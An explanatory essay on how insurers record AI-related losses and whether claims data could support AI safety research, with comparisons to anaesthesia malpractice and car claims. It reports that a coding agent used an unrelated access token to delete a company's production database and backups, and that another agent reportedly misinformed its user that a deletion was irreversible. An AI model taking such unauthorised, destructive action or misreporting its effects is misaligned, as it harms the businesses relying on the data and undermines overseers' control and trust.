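# How insurers classify AI losses, and whether their records can serve safety research

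## How an AI failure becomes an insurance record

When a company reports a loss, its insurer opens a claim file, which holds the correspondence, expert reports, codes and payments for that claim. Some of these files now concern losses that involve AI. Regulation Tomorrow, a law-firm blog, cites 2026 research by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals reported that their clients had already had losses linked to AI. These files raise two questions for AI safety research. The first is whether ambiguous classification keeps companies from reporting such losses and researchers from studying them. The second is whether insurers' loss data could serve as an incident database, a collection of failures from which researchers can learn what goes wrong and how often.

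*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles an AI system can play in a loss: the cause, the tool, the product that failed, or part of the background. A loss is AI-related if an AI system played any of these roles. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use led to harm, whether or not anyone had insurance. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not.

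### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data those companies relied on. Most of the public information about the incident comes from the founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, which hosted the database, and both have something to defend.

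Crane identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway one command, which deleted a storage volume holding production data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. Crane restored service from a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

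Railway disputes part of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the backups only looked unavailable, that Railway kept further copies offsite, and that the customer got all the data back. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), dates the recovery to 27 April and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

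Even the length of the outage is uncertain. Euronews, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), put it at more than 30 hours. But Crane wrote that Railway had been unable to say for 30 hours whether it could recover the data. Customers were already working from the old copy by then, so the outage was probably shorter. The difference would matter to an insurer paying for lost income.

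Retellings of the incident have added errors. The AI Incident Database's page *Railway API* uses the word "reportedly" and mentions the recovery. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), leaves out the recovery and files the event partly under real estate.

Crane wrote about contacting lawyers but did not mention insurance. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the deletion as a possible claim and found no public sign that PocketOS had suitable cover or that an insurer had responded. This section therefore describes the route such a loss would ordinarily take.

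### From the failure to the insurer

The first records are automatic logs. The agent's software may log its instructions and the commands it issued, and the hosting company may log the requests it received. Different companies hold these logs. A customer typically controls the record of what it sent to a model and what came back, as Leung and colleagues point out, while the model's vendor controls the internal details of the model version and its safety filters. Nobody keeps these records for insurance claims, and they may be sparse. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary's view of the problem, Li calls the audit trail in two other agent incidents "thin".

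When staff detect a failure, they start to document it by sending messages, opening support tickets and putting together a timeline. Crane's post is one such document, and it includes the explanation the agent gave when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it afterwards, in answer to a question. In a 2025 incident on Replit, another coding platform, the agent reportedly told its user, wrongly, that the deletion could not be reversed. Leung and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction in such a case has to rely on logs and backups instead of the agent's account.

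An insurer learns of an AI failure only when the company gives notice, which means reporting a claim, a loss or circumstances that may lead to one. According to Friedland's actuarial textbook, *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, notice can be a phone call, an online form, a message to a broker or a lawyer's letter. The company or its broker describes what happened, and the insurer records the dates of the loss and the report.

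The type of policy determines which date counts. An occurrence policy applies if the harm happened while the policy was in force. A claims-made policy applies if someone makes and reports the claim while the policy is in force. Werner and Modlin's textbook on insurance pricing explains that the event must also fall after the company first bought the claims-made cover. Suppose a rental company sued PocketOS in 2027 over bookings lost in April 2026. An occurrence policy from 2026 could apply, or a claims-made policy from 2027 if PocketOS had held that cover since before the deletion. A dataset sorted by policy year would therefore list the same deletion under 2026 or 2027, depending on which type of policy applied.

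### Choosing a line of business

The insurer next assigns the claim to a line of business, a type of insurance with its own policies and records. These are the main ones for AI-related losses:

- Cyber insurance covers data breaches, network interruptions and privacy claims, chiefly those that follow unauthorised access or a system failure.
- Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers a technology company whose product or service fails and costs a customer money.
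- Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in professional advice or services.
- General liability insurance covers injury or damage to other people that arises from a company's premises, operations or products.
- Property insurance covers the company's own buildings and equipment.
- Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, including computer fraud and fraudulent transfers.
- Directors and officers insurance (D&O) covers claims against executives over how they ran the company.
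- Employment practices insurance covers claims by workers, for example over discrimination in hiring.
- Media liability insurance covers claims such as defamation and copyright infringement.

The boundaries between types of coverage are loose. Friedland counts professional liability as part of general liability, though companies often buy the two separately, so a total for "general liability" may or may not include claims over bad advice. AI makes losses even harder to classify. The insurer Chubb warns brokers in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* that AI-driven events "will not arrive labelled as 'AI claims'" but as cyber breaches, fraud losses, negligence or suits against directors. PocketOS's own costs, for restoring data and for lost income, might go to a cyber policy. If its customers demanded compensation, that might be a tech E&O claim. The same deletion could then appear in two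 separate files, in different departments or at different insurers, with nothing to connect them.

Whether either policy would pay depends on its wording. Coverage is affirmative when the policy expressly covers a named risk. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from coverage, and new US standard wording for general liability does this for generative AI. Insurers often make such changes by endorsement, a document that alters a standard policy's terms. Coverage is silent when the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes the risk, so a policy may cover an AI loss even though nobody wrote it with AI in mind.

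PocketOS shows how uncertain silent coverage can be. Cyber policies are written with an intruder in mind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), but at PocketOS the company's own agent used a valid token. Some cyber insurers now sell endorsements under which a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, though these may not help a company that had no security failure in the usual sense. AI cover also often carries a sublimit, which is a lower cap for one kind of loss. In the magazine's example, a $5 million programme would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

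### Investigation, coding and closure

A claims adjuster, who may work for the insurer or an outside firm, investigates. The adjuster first decides whether a valid policy covers the loss. Friedland lists fourteen things adjusters generally review, including the policy's dates, exclusions, endorsements and limits and the extent of the damage. Only two, the extent of fault and whether other parties share it, bear directly on why the loss happened.

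The adjuster adds notes, letters and estimates to the file, and outside experts may add reports. Where lawyers direct the work, some of it can be kept from outsiders under legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from disclosure to the other side. Regulators also set minimum documentation requirements. The California Code of Regulations, under *File and Record Documentation*, requires enough detail for an examiner to reconstruct the relevant events, their dates and the insurer's actions.

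For an AI system, a record of the event may not be enough. Leung and colleagues distinguish event reconstruction, which establishes what happened, from state reconstruction, which establishes what the system consisted of at the time: its instructions, the material it had retrieved, the model version, the tools and credentials it could access, and any approvals people had given. A file could clearly document that a command deleted a database on 24 April and when the insurer learned of it, but include none of these details.

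Coding reduces the file to a row in a database. According to Werner and Modlin, the row usually contains policy and claim identifiers, the relevant dates, whether the claim is open or closed, the amounts paid and the amount set aside for future payment. Insurers also assign a cause-of-loss code, which is supposed to state what produced the loss. Guidewire, which makes claims software, gives "Abandonment, Death, or Fire" as examples for its general loss-cause field. With codes that general, an insurer could record a PocketOS claim as lost data without mentioning the agent.

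Insurers can record more details about a claim, but pricing gives them only a weak reason to. Werner and Modlin explain that an insurer can build into its price formula only what it knows about every customer when it quotes. The insurer learns only afterwards that an agent found a stray token on a Friday afternoon. That detail could help explain why some claims cost more than others, but the insurer could not use it to price the next customer's policy unless it added a question about it to the application form.

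The insurer then pays, settles or denies the claim, unless the company drops it. The insurer pays only the part of the loss above the retention, which is the initial amount the insured company covers itself. The claim is then closed, but it can be reopened. In an example from Friedland, an insurer first valued a car accident claim at $15,000, closed it at $26,000 a little over a year after the report, reopened it almost eleven months later and finally closed it at $49,000. Data copied after the first closing would have shown little more than half the final cost. Denial can also leave a record with less detail, because an adjuster who finds an exclusion that plainly applies has little reason to investigate why the AI agent acted as it did.

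### What the insurer needs and what the researcher needs

An insurer must decide whether the policy covers the loss and how much it owes, while a safety researcher wants to know what caused the failure, what conditions allowed it, how often such failures occur and how much harm they do. Suppose PocketOS had claimed under a cyber policy and the insurer had paid. The entries below are invented, but they use the kinds of fields that insurers keep.

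| Field | Possible entry | What a researcher would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Line of business | Cyber | Any sign that the loss involved AI |
| Dates of loss and report | 24 and 28 April 2026 | How long the token had been within the agent's reach |
| Cause of loss | Data deletion | Whether a person, a script or an agent sent the command |
| Other parties at fault | Hosting provider | What the agent's instructions were, and which narrower tokens PocketOS could have used |
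| Amount paid | Recovery costs and lost income above the retention | What the rental companies lost |
| Status | Closed | Whether other customers face the same conditions |

This record could pass an audit. It would support the payment and help an actuary estimate future costs, but a researcher looking for agent failures would not find it.

The amount paid is also a poor guide to how badly the agent behaved. Railway's recovery of the data would have lowered that amount without changing what the agent did. On 24 April, Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used gave them none. Railway later extended the delay to that interface. If it had done so a few days earlier, the same command might have been a near miss, and PocketOS would have had little or nothing to claim for.

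The conditions that contribute to a loss tend to become visible only when cases are compared. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replied that the same delete command worked immediately and permanently. The thread does not establish whether an AI agent was involved, but the same safeguard was missing in both cases. An adjuster with only PocketOS's file would have had no reason to know about the earlier deletion.

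To turn a count of failures into a rate, a researcher also needs exposure, the amount of activity at risk. Insurers measure exposure in units that suit their pricing. Werner and Modlin's examples include a nurse insured for a year and each hundred dollars of payroll. With a count of insured software companies, a researcher could calculate claims per company but not deletions per thousand agent tasks, which is closer to what someone comparing two agents would want.

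The insurer does have one financial reason to investigate the cause. After paying, it may have a right of subrogation, which lets it recover the money from a third party that was at fault. In the PocketOS case, that party could be Railway or Cursor, and the dispute over the token would then matter a good deal to the insurer. Leung and colleagues caution that the right depends on the contracts between the companies, any caps on the vendor's liability, and what records the vendor will hand over. If a contract rules out recovery, the insurer can close the file with the cause still in dispute.

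## What claims files taught safety researchers in medicine and motoring

A safety researcher would learn very little from the invented PocketOS record, but some claims data are more informative. Anesthesiologists in the United States have studied patient injuries through malpractice insurers' files since the mid-1980s. Researchers backed by car insurers use claims to find out whether features such as automatic braking work. Since 2023, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the reinsurer Swiss Re have also compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers, so people already use claims data to measure the safety of at least one AI system.

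### The Anesthesia Closed Claims Project

In the early 1980s anesthesiologists were 3% of insured doctors in the US but accounted for 11% of the money that malpractice insurers paid for patient injuries. Their premiums soared. As Cheney recounts in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (1999), the society's president started several programmes in 1984 to prevent injuries, which were expected to lower premiums. Cheney directed one of them, the Closed Claims Project. Serious anesthetic injuries are so rare that they are hard to study even with records from several hospitals, but malpractice insurers already had cases from across the country in their files.

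The file on a closed claim typically holds the hospital record, statements from the staff involved, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony and the cost of any settlement or award. It also holds the anesthesia record, which staff fill in during the operation, usually before anyone knows there will be a dispute. A record made at the time is better evidence of what happened than an explanation given afterwards, such as the one from PocketOS's agent.

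Practising anesthesiologists volunteer to read the files at the insurers' offices and fill in a standard form that comes with detailed instructions. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Exploratory Data Analysis Request Form*, the data include the patient's characteristics, the operation, the type of anesthesia, the standard of care and the settlement. The damaging event, such as a blocked airway, has a separate entry from the complication, such as brain damage. A dataset with only the complication would be of little use for prevention.

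An anesthesiologist on the project's staff then checks each judgement about the cause of the injury and the quality of care. A doubtful one goes to a colleague, and if the disagreement persists, three investigators discuss the claim and decide. The project removes anything that identifies the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer, and nobody can match an entry to its original file. This protects the people involved, but a researcher with a new question cannot go back to the original file.

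By 1999 the database held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations, which covered about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists then practising in the US. It has since passed 10,000 claims. The project left out dental injuries because doctors already understood how they happen and insurers usually gathered little information about them.

### What the files revealed

The project's first notable finding came from 14 of its first 900 claims. In each, a young, healthy patient under spinal anesthesia had suddenly gone into cardiac arrest. Staff had responded appropriately, but six patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. An anesthesiologist might never see one such case, but having 14 together let Cheney and colleagues propose that chest compressions delivered too little blood to the brain when the anesthetic had blocked a patient's nerves. They recommended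 giving epinephrine as soon as the heart rate and blood pressure drop severely. Later reports confirmed that the problem begins suddenly and that early drug treatment works.

Breathing problems turned out to be far more common. Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, attributed 522 of 1,541 claims to them, or 34%. Death or brain damage followed in 85% of these cases. Three mechanisms accounted for about three-quarters of them:

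| Mechanism | Claims | Detail from the files |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate ventilation | 196 | Reviewers could tell that the patient had not exchanged enough gas, but not exactly why |
| Breathing tube in the oesophagus instead of the windpipe | 94 | Where staff had listened for breath sounds and recorded it, 48% had wrongly concluded that the tube was in place |
| Difficulty inserting the tube | 87 | Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented only 36% of these outcomes |

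A cause-of-loss code would lose details like the 48% figure. That figure identifies a standard check that often failed in the cases that ended badly, though claims cannot show how often the check fails in general. The largest group shows that even a full file has limits. Caplan and colleagues suggested that investigators might need to start collecting data as soon as staff recognise a critical incident.

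In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989), anesthesiologists reviewed 1,175 claims from 17 insurers, covering all kinds of injury, and considered whether additional monitoring would have prevented each bad outcome. They could count any device available at the time of the review, even if the doctor could not have had it during the operation. They were therefore judging what might protect future patients rather than whether the doctor had been negligent.

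The reviewers had enough information to judge 1,097 cases, and they considered 31.5% of the outcomes preventable. In 93% of the preventable cases, they thought that using a pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, together with a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could have helped. Ranked by severity, the median preventable case was a death. Settlements and judgments cost 11 times as much in preventable cases as in the others, so insurers had a financial reason to care about the result.

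Hindsight can bias such judgements. A reviewer who knows that a patient died may readily believe that an alarm would have saved them. The project's checks can show that reviewers agree, but the reviewers could all be wrong in the same direction.

The project's coding can also separate equipment failure from user error. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* covers 40 claims from 1990 to 2011 that involved equipment such as ventilators and oxygen supplies. Reviewers found provider error in 34 of them, seven of which also involved equipment failure. They judged that checking the machine before anesthesia would have prevented 35% of the 40 claims. A similar field for AI-related losses could record whether an agent malfunctioned, a company gave it too much access, or both.

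### Whether the project made anesthesia safer

Advocates of AI insurance cite the project as a success. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, credits it with best practices that "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities". Both the size of the reduction and the project's part in it are open to dispute.

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, said that anesthesia deaths had fallen from two per 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed the published studies and found too little evidence for such a large decline. Definitions varied widely, with some studies counting only deaths on the operating table and others counting deaths up to 30 days later. Lagasse suspected that the Institute's low figure came from a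 study of fairly healthy patients that counted only deaths due solely to anesthesia.

Lagasse also examined 347 deaths at two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. Panels of anesthesiologists concluded that errors by anesthesia staff had contributed to 14 of them, about one per 13,000 anesthetics. That is at least fifteen times the rate the Institute reported. Only three of the 14 led to legal action within a year. Some claims may have come later, but a dataset built from claims would probably have missed most of these deaths.

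Later evidence does point to an improvement, though a much smaller one than the Institute's figures suggest. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, a survey of one teaching hospital, notes that most recent studies found fewer than one anesthesia-related death per 10,000, one-half to one-third of the rate in studies from the 1980s.

The project's own data also suggest improvement. Cheney reported that death and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the 1990s. But that share could have fallen only because minor claims increased. If 56 of 100 claims were severe, and the number of minor claims then rose from 44 to 125, the severe share would drop to 31% with just as many patients dead or brain-damaged. Cheney acknowledged this problem but thought that falling insurance premiums implied a real reduction. Premiums are indirect evidence, however, since they also depend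 on competition between insurers and changes in the law.

Cheney's team then looked for signs that the new monitors were responsible, and the claims fit the pattern one would expect if they were. Claims for severe injury from inadequate ventilation had become less common, and so, to a lesser extent, had those from misplaced breathing tubes. Oximeters and capnometers should catch both problems. Claims from difficulty inserting the tube, which the monitors should not affect, had stayed about the same.

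But the share of death and brain damage claims due to heart and circulation problems rose from 13% to 25% over the same period. Cheney suggested that monitoring might have made diagnosis more accurate. If so, breathing-related injuries may have appeared to fall partly because doctors were assigning similar deaths to a different cause. Cheney concluded that researchers could not tell from closed claims whether better monitoring had caused the change.

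The project's influence on the adoption of monitors is also easy to overstate. The devices had been in clinical use since the mid-1980s, before Tinker and Caplan published their analyses. Cheney wrote that the society's standards committee considered the project's findings when it decided to require monitoring, but did not argue that the standards depended on them. The findings were useful because they were the only substantial national evidence supporting the requirement at the time, but this falls well short of showing that claims research caused the fall in deaths.

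The better argument for the project is that it found patterns and showed researchers where to look next. When claims involving children did not show why their hearts had stopped, the project helped set up a registry in 1994 to collect such cases directly from hospitals. By 1999, 63 institutions had submitted nearly 300 cases from more than a million anesthetics. Because the registry's data included the number of anesthetics, researchers could calculate a rate of 2.7 cardiac arrests per 10,000 anesthetics, which they could not do with the claims database.

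### Car claims per insured year

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), analyses insurance claims. A vehicle identification number connects each claim to a make, model and model year. To study an optional feature, HLDI also needs to know which individual cars have it.

HLDI divides the number of claims by insured vehicle years. One car insured for a year counts as one vehicle year, as do two cars insured for six months each (Claims Journal, 2012). The Closed Claims Project had no comparable denominator because it had no data on how many anesthetics the insured doctors had given.

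Without reconstructing any crashes, HLDI measured how insurance claims differed for cars with rear automatic braking, which stops a reversing car before it hits something. Cars with the feature had 28% fewer property damage liability claims and 10% fewer collision claims, according to Automotive Fleet's *Vehicles with Rear Autobrake Have 28% Fewer Property Damage Liability Claims* (2021). Property damage liability pays for the other vehicle when the insured driver is at fault, and collision cover pays for the driver's own.

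The comparison is less reliable the more the drivers differ. Automotive Fleet reported that in an earlier study of optional safety features, HLDI controlled for the driver's age and gender, the state where the car was kept and the collision deductible. None of these fully measures how careful a driver is, and careful drivers may be more likely to pay extra for safety equipment. Some cars are also driven more than others in an insured year.

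Average claim cost can mislead as well. Carrier Management (2022) reported that rear automatic braking reduced collision claims under $2,000 by more than 20%, and the average cost of the remaining claims went up. Suppose a group of cars produces five $1,000 claims and five $5,000 claims. If a new feature prevents two of the small ones, the total cost falls from $30,000 to $28,000, but the average rises from $3,000 to $3,500. Someone looking only at the average could conclude that the feature had made crashes worse. The same could happen with AI agents if a new safeguard prevented minor failures but not major ones.

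Features also change over time and come in combinations. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, which compared six bundles of features and four systems sold separately. The study found that the benefits increased as Mazda combined and updated the systems. A similar analysis for AI would need a dataset that records the model version and the safeguards around it, since one product name could cover many systems.

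### Waymo's liability claims

Swiss Re insures other insurance companies, so it has data on a very large number of human drivers. It led the first comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers, covering 3.8 million miles that the cars drove in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo (2023) announced that the cars had no bodily injury claims and that property damage claims were significantly less frequent than for human drivers.

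A second study extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. It counted third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the vehicle's insurer for damage or injury. According to Waymo's announcement, quoted by Human Progress, the human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
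|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The study also made a stricter comparison, with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 that had features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86% in property damage claims and 90% in bodily injury claims relative to this group. The age of the comparison cars therefore does not fully explain Waymo's advantage.

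The bodily injury result rests on only two claims, and both were still open. With four claims, the reduction would have been 85%, which is still large, but the exact percentage means little when there are so few claims. Liability claims also leave out crashes for which nobody claims against the vehicle's insurer, including many in which another driver was at fault. They are therefore useful for judging responsibility but undercount crashes. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the study, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay them for many reasons besides responsibility.

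Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and its staff helped write the study, so independent evidence is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by three IIHS researchers, used no Waymo claims. It took driverless-car crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government and human crashes from state police records. Over nearly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

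The 68% is compatible with the claims study because a police-reportable crash is a different event from a liability claim. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, according to an IIHS estimate in ConsumerAffairs (2026), so the researchers kept only the Waymo crashes that a typical driver would have reported. They also discarded roughly a quarter of the driverless-car reports because they were duplicates or described events that happened off public roads or were not really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Counting all the federal reports would have produced a much less favourable result for Waymo.

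The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, although the sample was small. An overall figure therefore depends partly on where the cars have driven.

Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is about eight times the 25.3 million miles in the second Swiss Re study, so a new comparison could include far more claims and give a much more precise estimate, particularly for injuries.

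### Conditions for useful claims data

These three projects suggest five conditions that make claims data useful for safety research: access to full files, expert coding, a stable definition of the event, known exposure, and publication. No project fully meets all five.

| Condition | Closed Claims Project | HLDI | Swiss Re and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to full files | Yes, at insurers' offices | Not needed to count claims | Waymo's own claims |
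| Expert coding | Anesthesiologists, with a second review | Little needed beyond matching claims to vehicles and features | Little needed |
| Stable event | Malpractice claim over an anesthetic injury | Claim under one type of cover | Third-party liability claim |
| Known exposure | No | Insured vehicle years | Miles |
| Publication | Papers, with restricted access to data | Study results | Study results |

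The essential conditions depend on the research question. The Closed Claims Project needed full files and expert readers to explain why patients died, but it didn't need exposure data. HLDI needs exposure data and a consistent way to count claims to measure whether automatic braking reduces them, but it doesn't need an account of how each crash happened. AI safety researchers want to know both why agents fail and how often, so they would need all five conditions.

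AI claims currently fall short on each. Full files are hard to find because an AI-related loss may not be marked as one, whereas an anesthesia claim names an anesthesiologist. Trout and colleagues estimate that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent coverage within such policies. Even when researchers find a file, it may lack the logs and model details that only a vendor holds.

Expert coding would require people who understand both AI systems and claims. AI has no close equivalent yet to the anesthesia profession, whose members could read one another's records. Wei and Heim (2025) describe incident investigation in AI as still immature in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers train adjusters in AI and consider requiring a structured forensic report before settling major claims.

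AI incidents also lacked an agreed definition as of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by counting something narrower, such as claims in which an AI agent deleted a customer's data, but they would have to apply the same definition across insurers and keep it when products changed.

The hardest gap to close may be the lack of data on exposure, or how much a system is used. US law requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios. For the others, even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate. AI agents present a similar problem, because usually only the companies that run them or supply the models know how many tasks they perform. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers work with model providers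 to track their customers' use.

Whether insurers publish their loss data depends partly on incentives, since an insurer with better data can price more accurately than its competitors. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage will fade quickly in AI because the technology changes so fast, so insurers should lose less by sharing. They propose an industry database similar to those for cyber losses, alongside a voluntary reporting system like the one in aviation. Even a successful project can later restrict access. The American Society of Anesthesiologists currently offers its members exploratory analyses of claims from 2005 to 2018 but does not grant requests for research data. Urman, Boden and colleagues (2026), in *Medication Safety in Anesthesiology*, instead used the database of a single national malpractice insurer.

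Claims data also arrive slowly. Cheney estimated that a claim usually took about five years from the injury to close and enter the database. That delay matters less in anesthesia than in AI, because breathing tubes and lungs change little in five years. With the same delay, an AI claims database in December 2026 would mostly describe failures from 2021 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT.

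## What happened to loss records under silent cyber coverage

By the mid-2010s, insurers had begun to realise that policies for fires, shipping accidents and negligence might also have to pay for cyberattacks. The industry called this "silent cyber". Regulators and insurers then spent years making policies state whether they covered cyberattacks. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the think tank CSIS, silent cyber is the main precedent that insurers have in mind for AI. The new wording made it easier to tell which policy would pay for a cyber loss, but added little to the record of why losses happened.

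### How cyber losses reached other policies

An all-risks property policy covers any physical loss or damage that the insurer has not excluded, so an insurer that never considered malware could end up covering the damage it caused. Liability policies had a similar problem because they cover a type of claim, such as a customer alleging negligence, whatever technology was involved.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises insurers' finances, looked into this between October 2015 and June 2016. In *Cyber underwriting risk*, a letter to insurers' chief executives, Moulder (2016) reported that the reasons for the exposure varied. Aviation insurers used no cyber exclusions because they thought the risk was minimal or zero. Property insurers knew that an attack on an industrial site could be expensive, but few had excluded such attacks or worked out how to price them. Directors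 and officers insurers could not reasonably exclude cyber losses, because their policies are meant to cover the broad range of risks that executives face.

Insurers did not know how much they might owe. The PRA surveyed them in May 2018, and a follow-up letter, *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019), reports that their estimates of silent exposure in property, marine, aviation and transport policies ranged from zero to the full policy limits. The estimates varied this much even though marine insurers already widely used a cyber exclusion, CL380. Two insurers with identical sets of 100 policies, each with a $10 million limit, could have reported exposures of zero and $1 billion. Sweeney thought some of the variation reflected real differences between insurers' policies, but much of it came from different perceptions of the risk.

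Past claims could not settle the question, because claims departments had trouble recognising silent cyber claims. Sweeney blamed a lack of expertise and inflexible claims processes. If malware made a machine overheat and the adjuster recorded "fire", nobody could later find that claim by searching for cyber losses. Actuarial Post's *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* describes a survey of 14 insurers and reinsurers in which only two (14%) had data ready to assess their silent exposure. The rest relied on manual or proxy methods.

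### What NotPetya cost, and which policies paid

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through Ukrainian accounting software to companies in at least 64 countries. It demanded a ransom, but most victims could not recover their files.

Property Claim Services (PCS), part of the data company Verisk, estimates insurers' combined losses from catastrophes. PCS started to include silent cyber losses only in September 2018, about fifteen months after the NotPetya attack (Insurance Journal, 2018). By July 2019, Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* put the insured loss from the attack at more than $3 billion. About 85% of it fell on property policies that did not expressly cover cyber.

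Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* gives another PCS estimate of just under $3.3 billion, about 90% of it from silent cyber. The shares may differ partly because the 85% figure covers only property policies. PCS had also seen small losses under errors and omissions policies and kidnap and ransom policies.

The pharmaceutical company Merck accounted for about $2 billion of the total. Of this, $1.75 billion was silent and $250 million came from a cyber policy. Someone who searched only cyber claims would have found one-eighth of Merck's insured loss. The $1.75 billion equals the combined limits of Merck's property policies, which suggests that PCS assumed those policies would pay in full. Insurers later disputed about $700 million of that coverage and settled for an undisclosed amount, so the industry total may include money that insurers never paid.

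Insured losses were also a poor guide to total harm. Verisk estimates that WannaCry, another 2017 malware outbreak, caused about $4 billion in economic losses, compared with $10 billion for NotPetya. But insurers lost only $50–60 million on WannaCry and at least 50 times as much on NotPetya. Verisk attributes the difference to NotPetya having hit larger companies and interrupted their business in ways that their property insurance covered. WannaCry would also have fallen below the $250 million threshold that PCS set for cyber catastrophes, so a dataset limited to those events would have left out one of the most damaging attacks on record.

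In 2019, two years after NotPetya, FedEx shareholders sued over the malware's impact on the company's subsidiary TNT Express. Verisk warned that directors and officers insurers might also face losses, and that these could add more than 30% to the industry total. A claims database could easily record the FedEx suit as a shareholder lawsuit, with no link to the property claims from the same malware.

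Even where the industry labeled a loss as cyber, the label was broad. An earlier Verisk table described Merck's loss as "wiper", Equifax's as "breach" and Southwest's as "system failure". "Wiper" means the software destroyed data, but it doesn't indicate how the software got in or why it spread so far.

### Merck v. ACE

Lawsuits can reveal details that a loss table leaves out. Merck's dispute with its insurers lasted more than five years, and much of what the public knows about it comes from the 2023 opinion of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company*.

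Merck had 26 all-risks property policies, arranged in three layers, which together would pay up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Calling this coverage silent is slightly misleading, because the policies expressly counted corrupted data and software as physical damage and covered lost income if a malicious act against Merck made its computer equipment fail. They did not address cyberattacks by governments. Since a policy can explicitly cover cyber damage without addressing who caused it, "silent" is an unreliable yes-or-no field in a dataset.

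Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. They replied with a reservation of rights, a letter that keeps open the option of refusing to pay. In March 2018 most of them objected that the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, later concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and most of the insurers formally denied coverage later that month.

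The trial court ruled for Merck. The appeals court dates the decision to 6 December 2021, though press reports usually place it in early 2022. The trial judge reasoned that both sides knew cyberattacks were becoming more common, yet the insurers had left the exclusion almost unchanged for years, so Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare.

Eight insurers, with $699 million of coverage at stake, appealed. They argued that "hostile" included any government action that showed ill will. The appeals court rejected this argument on 1 May 2023. Under New Jersey law, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts interpret exclusions narrowly. The judges held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a company supplying accounting software to commercial customers did not qualify, whoever was behind it. They declined to say which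 cyberattacks would qualify.

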